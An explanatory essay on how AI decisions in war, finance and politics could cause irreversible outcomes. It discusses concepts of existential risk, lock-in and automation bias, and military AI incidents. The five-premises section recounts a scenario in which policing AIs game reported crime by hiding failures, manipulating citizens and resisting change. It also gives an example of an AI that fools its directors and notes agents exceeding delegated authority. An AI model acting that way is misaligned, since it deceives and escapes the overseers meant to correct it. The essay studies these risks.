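# Irreversible long-run effects of AI decisions in war, the economy and politics

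## The concern and the argument for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly make or influence decisions in war, the economy and politics. Some researchers fear that these decisions could cause outcomes that nobody can undo, such as a nuclear war that starts with a false alarm, an economy in which most people have lost their bargaining power, or a government that its citizens can no longer remove. The concern is about consequential decisions, meaning those that affect many people or have lasting effects. It does not depend on AI systems hating people or wanting to rule them.

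In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. An AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN investigation based on four anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* recounts that the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard report, which officers treated as ordinary intelligence. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and called off the operation.

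In finance, the difficulty is the number and speed of the actions. The Bank of England had said for years that its existing rules could contain the risks of AI. In June 2026 its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden (2026), gave a speech to a European Central Bank forum, *Agents of change*. She urged central banks to adapt fast to AI systems that trade and make payments by themselves. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that Breeden said having a person check every such action is "unlikely to be realistic".

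In politics, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot named Diella the rank of minister in September 2025 and the job of cleaning up the awarding of state contracts. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that Rama said the government was not delegating final decisions to it. A year later, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, and the opposition had asked the Constitutional Court who is responsible for its decisions, according to El País Uruguay's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

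People could still correct the course of events in all three cases. The fear is that in other cases people will look closely too late, or nobody will still have the power to act on what they find.

### Origins of the concern

The worry is older than modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against the common assumption of the time that a machine can produce only what its makers put in, so people can always step in and change its course. He pointed to checkers programs that adjusted their strategy using records of past games and could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

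Wiener's main point was that people can lose control of a machine that is no more intelligent than they are if it acts faster than they do, because they may understand what it did only after it has finished. An off switch does not solve the problem, because an operator has to know that something is going wrong before using it. Wiener compared an operator without this feedback to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because the body no longer signals its position.

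Speed does the most damage when someone has also stated the machine's purpose badly. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine that controls the button in a push-button war. Nobody could train it on real wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules while destroying the country. Both cases were thought experiments, and only the manufacturer could start again afterward. Wiener concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot interfere, they had better be sure of its purpose beforehand.

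In 2002 Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster or adapt to it, while a terminal one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Societies have learned to handle epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, but Bostrom argued that this method does not work for existential risks because humanity would get no second try.

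The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Ord's *The precipice* (2020) distinguishes three forms: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that civilisation can never leave. The dystopia matters most for decisions in the economy and politics, which could lead to one without any single disaster.

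*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom's definition sets the threshold needlessly high and relegates historical violence on a planetary scale to a lesser category. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions, which differ, for example, on whether an event counts because of how things actually turn out or because of how much it worsened the prospects at the time. The general concern does not depend on this dispute, because an outcome can be irreversible for one country or one generation without being existential for the species.

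Permanence also upsets the usual way of weighing risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, adapted a formula from risk analysis:

Risk = (hazard × exposure × vulnerability) / ability to cope

A chemical plant can lower its risk by using milder substances (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). The formula divides these three terms by the ability to cope, which is zero after a permanent disaster, so the risk has no upper limit, however small the three terms are. The formula is notional. It explains why some researchers refuse to accept a small chance of permanent loss in exchange for ordinary benefits, but it doesn't help estimate how large that chance is.

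Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, applied this way of thinking to AI across society. They defined long-term effects as those that would still be felt in the far future, say from 100 years after a decision to develop or deploy the technology. AI could have such effects by making a global catastrophe or human extinction more or less likely, locking in some feature of the world, or making the world better or worse in some other lasting way. They looked for these effects in five areas: science, conflict and cooperation, the distribution of power, how societies form beliefs, and the values that guide the future.

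They could not tell whether faster science would do more good, by ending diseases, or more harm, by producing new weapons. They were more pessimistic about conflict, because they saw more investment in abilities that make war more likely than in those that help states cooperate. They described two ways automation could start a war by accident. Systems in the field, such as border patrols, could begin firing on each other, or a planning system far from the front could give a false warning of an imminent attack. They also doubted parts of their own case. Some effects "wash out". Without Edison, for example, somebody else would probably have invented the light bulb soon afterwards. They also found it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons lead directly to a global catastrophe.

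### Basic concepts

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own actions and uses tools such as a web browser or a payment account. An autonomous AI is an agent that acts without a person approving each action. Decision-support software sorts information and makes recommendations, and a person decides. The US military's Maven system is decision support, at least formally. According to Air Force Times, it merges satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons, and a built-in version of the AI model Claude ranks the targets by importance. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or about one every minute and a half.

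Three phrases describe where the person stands:

- With a human *in* the loop, the system acts only after a person approves.
- With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene.

Wiener's argument about speed applies most strongly to the human on the loop. A supervisor who officially has that role but cannot spot a mistake and react in time is out of the loop in practice.

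Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users intend. Developers train a system by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it scores well on some objective. Alignment is hard to achieve because many different aims could earn the same score. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of a system trained to further a company's goals. It might learn to maximise quarterly revenue instead, and end up colluding with the company's auditors and fooling its directors.

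Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it more measurably, as performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Much of the concern also applies to AI that falls short of AGI, as in the ship incident, which involved one analyst and one chatbot.

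By early 2025, the best AI models were outscoring PhD-level experts on difficult science questions. As of December 2026, AI agents, working alone or in large teams, often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. Techniques for aligning and monitoring these systems are still imperfect.

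### The argument in five premises

The concern can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. AI systems will determine many consequential decisions.
2. Some of these decisions will be badly wrong, or will serve only a few people, and nobody will correct them in time.
3. Some of the results cannot be undone.
4. AI can keep such results in place far longer than human institutions have lasted.
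5. None of this needs a conscious or hostile machine.

A scenario in Clarke and Whittlestone's survey, which builds on earlier work by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, runs through all five. Governments automate law enforcement because the machines decide faster and better than officials and those who hold back fall behind. Developers have trained the systems to minimise *reported* crime, since they know no reliable way to train for real crime. At first both reported and real crime fall. Later the systems find that they can also lower reported crime by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens, and the statistics give no cause for alarm. By then the state has stopped training enough people to do the work, so it cannot do without the systems. The systems also resist attempts to change them, because reported crime would rise if people took over again. The harm comes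 from a target that differs from what people wanted, and no step requires malice or awareness. The scenario does assume that the systems become very good at deception and that no independent measure of crime survives. Today's evidence is much more modest. Clarke and Whittlestone note that predictive policing software already has a smaller version of the fault.

The possibility of faster technological change strengthens the second premise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions would still make decisions at their old speed. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would probably have led to a quite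 different and far riskier course.

The fifth premise extends the argument beyond misaligned machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes systemic risks, such as the concentration of power or a growing dependence on AI, which can arise from the combined effect of many ordinary uses even if no single system behaves badly. One such risk is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps.

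The first four premises form a chain, so it can be less likely that all four are true than that any one of them is. A reader who thinks each is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the probability of all four at about 41%. The fifth premise answers the objection that the danger cannot arise until a machine has a will of its own, and it adds no further step to the chain.

Every premise is open to dispute:

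- **Premise 1.** Rama insists that people keep the final decisions, and former military officials and others familiar with the Iran campaign told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human error lay behind an attack that critics had blamed on AI.
- **Premise 2.** Clarke and Whittlestone leave open whether smaller accidents will come first and prompt people to fix the problem in time.
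- **Premise 3.** Grey and Segerie cite an argument by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez that a collapse of civilisation without any later recovery is extremely unlikely.
- **Premise 4.** History gives a reason for doubt, in an example from Clarke and Whittlestone: Japan's samurai-dominated order largely did without firearms for over 200 years, until the threat of Western colonisation forced it to take them up again.
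- **Premise 5.** Many who expect AI far more intelligent than people think that everything depends on alignment, because an aligned system could then solve the remaining problems, a view that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes and rejects.

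## When a machine's output counts as a decision

Whether AI systems will determine many consequential decisions depends on what counts as determining one. Officials seldom admit that a machine makes the final decision. Rama denied it in Albania, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack in Iran and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Premise 1 is more plausible as a claim that machines control outcomes than as a claim that they hold the legal right to decide, which would have few examples today.

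### Four roles for a machine

A machine can take part in a decision in four ways, which differ in what happens when the responsible person does nothing.

| Role | What the machine does | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Supplies a fact or a summary | No action follows | A chatbot describes a ship's cargo |
| Recommends | Proposes a particular action | No action follows | Software ranks targets and suggests a weapon for each |
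| Acts unless vetoed | Gives a person the chance to object, then acts | The action goes ahead | A trading program places an order unless a supervisor cancels it |
| Acts alone | Acts without giving anyone that chance | The action goes ahead | A welfare system stops a family's payments |

The table describes procedures, which may not show whether a person or a machine actually controls the decision. A commander who approves every recommendation without reading it leaves as much to the machine as a supervisor who never uses a veto.

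*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for real control. The system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. The paper also describes a person *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall results instead of single actions. It points out that the usual models of oversight were made for software that sorts cases and hands its output to a person. An AI agent that takes hundreds of small steps has no single output to approve. Some agents have also exceeded the authority people gave them, so a list of what people have formally delegated understates what machines do.

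### Formal and effective authority

Economists studied this problem in companies long before AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but the board may be dominated by top executives, who often rubber-stamp their own divisions' projects.

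Their model has a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first neither knows what the projects are worth. The boss finds out with probability *E*, at a cost *g(E)* in time and effort that rises ever more steeply. The subordinate finds out with probability *e*. A boss who knows the facts picks the project that is best for her, worth *B*. A boss who doesn't know them approves whatever the subordinate proposes, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is

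*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

Suppose the boss is overloaded and learns the facts only 10% of the time, while the subordinate learns them 90% of the time. She makes her own choice in 10% of cases and approves the subordinate's proposal in 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither learns the facts, and no project goes ahead. She has the right to overrule every proposal, but the subordinate determines about nine in ten of the projects that go ahead.

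The boss in this example is sensible to approve an informed proposal, because at least one of the projects is very bad for her and choosing blindly would be riskier. Her effective authority shrinks when she has more to supervise or less time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once the documents arrive.

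A person who supervises a machine can be in the same position. In the model, however, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it, because a bad project would hurt him too, whereas a chatbot with no basis for an answer may still give a fluent one. This makes matters worse, because the 9% of cases in which both sides are ignorant, which are harmless in the model, can then lead to action.

Whether a supervisor overrules a machine also depends on her confidence. The boss in the model always overrules a proposal she knows to be worse, but a real supervisor may distrust her own judgment when it conflicts with the machine's. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is famous for having that confidence in 1983, when he disbelieved a computer's missile warning.

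This suggests a test for premise 1. A machine's output counts as a decision when a different output would have led to a different action and nobody with the right to refuse it had the time, information and confidence to do so.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, made public the near-boarding of the Chinese ship in spring 2026. The incident began with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from a special operations headquarters in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave the material to a chatbot, which drew on both public sources and classified intercepts and gave a wrong answer about the cargo.

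Accounts differ slightly on who combined the public and secret material. In The Indian Express, the analyst supplied the mixture, while in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined the two. CNN could not find out whether the tool was commercial or government-made. The two kinds may differ little, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

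According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst used AI a second time to put this answer into the standard format for intelligence reports, which military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Aircraft were in the air before somebody checked the underlying intelligence and discovered that the chatbot had contributed to the report.

It is unclear who that was and why they looked. Most accounts say "officials", while The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts". TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that no information is available on which checks the report had passed before it reached the people preparing the operation. A routine check may have caught the mistake, which would mean that a safeguard worked, though slowly, or someone may have caught it by luck because they happened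 to be suspicious.

The chatbot never ordered or proposed a boarding. In the table's terms, it only informed. But when the analyst accepted its answer, that answer settled the one fact on which the operation depended. The analyst could have checked it against the manifest. The second use of AI made commanders less likely to check, because they now had a familiar document that gave them no reason to ask where the claim came from. They still had the right to refuse but lacked the information they needed to use it. By the test above, the chatbot's output determined the preparations for the boarding, and people determined how the episode ended.

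A human analyst's mistake could have spread the same way. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating (2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*) that there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on. CNN also reported, from a single anonymous source, that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community. The Pentagon has not commented on the incident.

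### Lavender and Maven

In the ship incident, people stopped in time. People died in two other military cases, which are harder to interpret because the software's role is disputed.

Lavender is an Israeli system designed to identify members of Hamas as possible targets. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that in the early days of the Gaza war, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time, as Keating recounts. The magazine relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, some of whom described spending about 20 seconds on a target. The Israeli army disputed the account, saying that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts assess each target themselves. Both sides agree that the system exists, but the rubber-stamping is an allegation. If the allegation is true, Lavender fits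 the test for effective authority better than any other case here, because a reviewer cannot pick out the wrong names in 20 seconds.

The Maven system became controversial after an American missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Counts of the children killed range from 123, in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, to 168, according to Iranian state media. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school had its own website by the time of the strike.

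Much of what is known about the causes comes from officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to Bloomberg. According to The New Indian Express's retelling of their account, an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the main targeting database. Before the war, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days. The school passed several human reviews, including by imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout.

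Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both are right, people were relying on a check that nobody was making.

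No public evidence shows that AI chose the school or introduced the error. Albergotti's sources believed the compound came from a target list that people had built over decades. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search would have turned up the school, and on that view the strike shows a risk of using too little AI.

Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* gives a different reason to doubt that Maven was in control. CNN's sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the databases that the intelligence was badly out of date, and two of them said the motive was "expediency". If so, the commanders had the information they needed but chose to act quickly. This is hard to reconcile with the uniformly high confidence described by the officials in Bloomberg's report, unless the warnings never reached the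 reviewers below the commanders.

The error therefore entered at a different point in each case. The chatbot got the ship's cargo wrong, and Lavender allegedly picked some of the wrong people. At Minab the false information came from human records, and the software probably mattered because it let planners handle so many targets so fast. Maven cut staff work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to people familiar with the Pentagon's review. The Minab case is weak evidence that machines choose targets, but it is better evidence that human approval can have little effect when the process speeds up.

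### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It takes two forms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People miss problems that the system does not flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. The staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence would be an example of the first form, and the analyst who believed the chatbot would be an example of the second.

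In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct these when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The link with attitudes is only a correlation, because attitudes were not randomly assigned. The effect of effort is directly relevant to human oversight, because approving a recommendation usually takes one click, while rejecting it requires finding reasons.

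Most participants in such experiments have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on an online platform, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks they knew little about, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also gave experts tasks that suited them. The review suggests that many participants in the earlier experiments had no reason to check carefully.

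Experts can defer to machines too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. It also cites 2018 research on Kentucky judges, who at first adjusted to a risk assessment tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits. The judges' behaviour suggests that deference can wear off, at least where people have time and can see the results of their decisions.

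Experience with a system's failures may also help, because people who know how often it fails have good reason to limit what they leave to it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

None of these studies tested commanders in wartime, so they don't show how often officers wrongly accept a machine's advice. They do show that errors are more likely when predictions are difficult, corrections take a lot of effort and people have little incentive to check. Military targeting under time pressure meets at least the first two conditions. The officers are experts with a great deal at stake, which should make them less prone to these errors.

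### Why organisations hand over decisions

If human checks weaken when people rely on machines, the most obvious reason for organisations to accept that risk is speed. Maven is meant to relieve information overload, but it does more than display data. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that in Iran it also identified the unit best placed to hit a given target and generated plans of attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. An army that wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day cannot do this work by hand, so by choosing that pace it also chooses to rely on the software.

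Supervision also takes money and attention. Aghion and Tirole found that, in a certain sense, the best-run organisations are always overloaded. A boss who checked everything would spend too much on supervision and would discourage subordinates from finding things out for themselves. The same reasoning favours giving one person more AI output than they can check. Skilled reviewers can also be hard to find. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Maven project, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the job, according to The Decoder. He added that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

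Rivalry between countries also drives the adoption of AI. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to give about three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every level of secrecy, partly out of fear of falling behind China. People within an organisation compete too. Intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid spread of AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce and share reports faster. This makes analysts who check every source look slow compared with their less careful colleagues.

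Machines may also be better at some of the work. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can cause fewer fatal accidents than human drivers and still alarm the public with each one. Albergotti acknowledges that the comparison is limited because automation also makes more strikes possible. If software halved the error rate per strike but commanders ordered three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would rise by 50%.

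### The case that adoption will be slow

These pressures do not have to prevail. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. Electric motors brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and laws can change.

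They expect adoption to be slowest where errors do the most harm. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, for example in criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Where organisations moved faster, failures could slow adoption again. An external test of a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, found that it missed two thirds of cases.

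Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that there are options between approving a machine's every action and trusting it completely. Engineers can use many other controls, such as audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. Companies have a commercial reason to use them, because poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. As AI takes over more tasks, people's jobs would increasingly consist of directing and supervising it. On this view, people can hand work to machines without handing over power, and premise 1 wrongly equates the two.

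The American military's record in 2026 fits this picture badly in some ways. More than 1.3 million of its personnel used the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months, TechRadar reports. There is still no single standard for checking the various tools' output. Human safeguards also shrank. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme that called for up-to-date maps of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. Central Command's team for this work went from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's sources, and nobody from it reviewed the school in Minab.

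Other parts of the record support Narayanan and Kapoor. The number of GenAI.mil users is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. They sent tens of millions of prompts, or a few dozen each over five months, and nobody has published how many of these concerned a consequential decision. People still approved the targets in Iran. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the matter said these functions had already found anomalies.

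Narayanan and Kapoor also set military AI aside in their essay, because much of it is secret and its dynamics are unusual. The ship and the school therefore do not refute their argument about hospitals, insurers and courts, but they limit how reassuring it can be, since war is where a wrong decision can do the most damage in the least time. In the military cases, people have kept formal authority, as the essay would lead one to expect, but their effective authority has been less secure. These cases support Premise 1 in this narrower sense, although a handful of incidents cannot show how many decisions machines now determine.

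The argument that organisations will keep control also depends on their learning from accidents, and so far the record on Minab is mixed. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the release of the Pentagon's findings. But in October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, citing sources, that top officials intended to withhold them until after the elections at the earliest. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what service members had told the investigators, although commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have used that information to avoid similar mistakes.

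## What makes an outcome irreversible

Premise 3 holds that some results of decisions determined by AI cannot be undone. An army that learns from a mistaken strike may avoid the next one, for example, but it cannot bring back the people it killed. "Irreversible" has several meanings, and evidence that an outcome is irreversible in one sense is often poor evidence that it is irreversible in another. The standard keyboard layout and the loss of a species both look permanent, but enough money and effort could change every keyboard.

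### Impossible to undo, or too costly

In *Irreversibility*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) describes two ways an act can be irreversible. It can take away flexibility that people may want later, or it can destroy something that nothing else can replace. He also points out that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs in one direction, but that definition is too broad to rule anything out. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) adds that a loss can be irreparable even when people can do something about it, if what they can do isn't enough. A court can award money to the parents of a child who died in a mistaken strike, and the money may help them, but it doesn't bring back their child.

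An outcome is strictly irreversible when no amount of money or effort could restore the earlier state. Far more outcomes are irreversible only because reversing them costs more than anyone can or will pay. A government that has replaced its tax inspectors with software could train new inspectors, but it might not be able to afford the years of lost revenue. This kind of irreversibility can begin or end, because the cost depends on technology, wealth and who has to pay.

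There are also many degrees between reversible and irreversible. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a primary forest that farmers clear. A secondary forest may grow back that looks just like it but has a different ecology. Whether the loss is reversible therefore depends on whether people want back the trees or the ecosystem.

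*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, distinguishes effects that fade once nobody keeps them going from effects that people have to reverse actively. A rumour usually fades without help, while a law stays in force until somebody repeals it. Effects that do not fade are more worrying, because ending them takes somebody with both the power and the motive to act.

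### Path dependence

Path dependence concerns how an outcome came about, while irreversibility concerns whether anyone can leave it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the source of the best-known example of path dependence, defines a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the final outcome.

Christopher Sholes spent years rearranging the keys of his typewriter so that its metal arms would jam less often. Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics moved the R to the top row so that salesmen could type "TYPE WRITER" from that row alone. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and other inventors had already found ways to avoid the jams. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers used Remington's keyboard. Employers bought machines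 that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that most employers had. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, although the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

David gives three reasons why the QWERTY keyboard became hard to replace: a typist's skill had to match the machine's layout, the whole system became cheaper as more people used it, and typists could not easily learn another layout. Manufacturers could switch layouts cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

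The process resembles a game with an urn that holds one red and one white ball. A player draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises to two thirds, and after a second red, to three quarters. In versions of the game where a lead reinforces itself strongly enough, one colour eventually fills almost the whole urn, but nobody can predict at the start which one.

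Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the best and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily dislodge. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains the model with numbers. Some people prefer technology A and others prefer B. Each person initially gets a benefit of 10 from their preferred technology and 8 from the other. The benefit of each technology rises by 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so every later adopter chooses A.

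The model also shows how path dependence differs from lock-in. The first adoptions change the odds, but nothing is locked in until one technology has the decisive lead. Arthur (1983) accordingly lists inflexibility as a separate property of such processes in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work.

Puffert recounts that the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the typewriter story and the theory. They showed that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. More generally, they argued that people who can foresee a bad outcome and coordinate will avoid it. For example, the owner of a better technology can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. In their view, if nobody finds this worthwhile, the existing technology is the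 best one available after accounting for the cost of switching. Defenders of path dependence reply that adopters and suppliers often cannot foresee which technology will prove better, and that lock-in may happen before anyone knows.

This dispute matters for AI because it identifies two conditions that together would prevent a bad lock-in. People would have to see it coming, and somebody would have to gain from leading everyone away from it. The second condition is easier to meet in a market for office equipment than in an army or a ministry, where no rival supplier can profit from the switch.

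### Persistence and lock-in

Persistence is how long an effect lasts once it has occurred. A persistent effect need not be path-dependent. Electric light, for example, has lasted, but it would probably have come without Edison. Critics of long-term planning argue that most of the difference that present choices make disappears over time in the same way.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, replies that some effects may not. To answer the critics, an effect has to meet three conditions:

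- It is path-dependent, so it could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently.
- It is extremely persistent, lasting in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future.
- It is predictable in value, so that people have reason now to expect a better or worse future because of it.

The third condition excludes many events. A delayed train may determine which two passengers meet, and so who exists in every later generation, but nobody could say whether the world will be better for it. In MacAskill's personal judgment, about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be will be settled this century, mostly by events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

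*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, so people who live through a lock-in may not notice it.

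Suppose this observer gives each of five forms of government a 20% chance of prevailing in the long run. If a world war then raises one form's chance to 96% and lowers the others to 1% each, the war is a lock-in event. If it raises that chance to only 40% and lowers the others to 15% each, the war is an ordinary case of path dependence. MacAskill stresses that no sharp line separates the two. The definition also allows a locked-in society to keep changing, since a country could be locked into endless booms and busts.

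Ord, by contrast, describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". That wording leaves out a dictator with a firm grip on power who could abolish the dictatorship tomorrow but may never want to. MacAskill regards such cases as central to lock-in. Advanced technology could even remove the need for repression if it let rulers design citizens, most of them AI systems, who approve of the regime.

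Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a related reason to avoid Ord's wording, because it requires someone to decide whose options count. If engineers build an AI system to dislike a certain change, it is unclear whether the system is "able" to make that change. A definition based on probability avoids this problem but relies on probabilities that nobody can check directly.

A change that the dictator could make but never will is as unattainable for the dictator's subjects as an impossible one. Coordination would be enough to replace QWERTY, because hardly anyone defends it, but powerful people defend a dictatorship, so its opponents have to persuade them, outlast them or take their power away.

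### The value of waiting

If an outcome may be irreversible, it can be better to wait before causing it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out this idea in 1974. Economists call the benefit of waiting "option value" or, in environmental economics, "quasi-option value".

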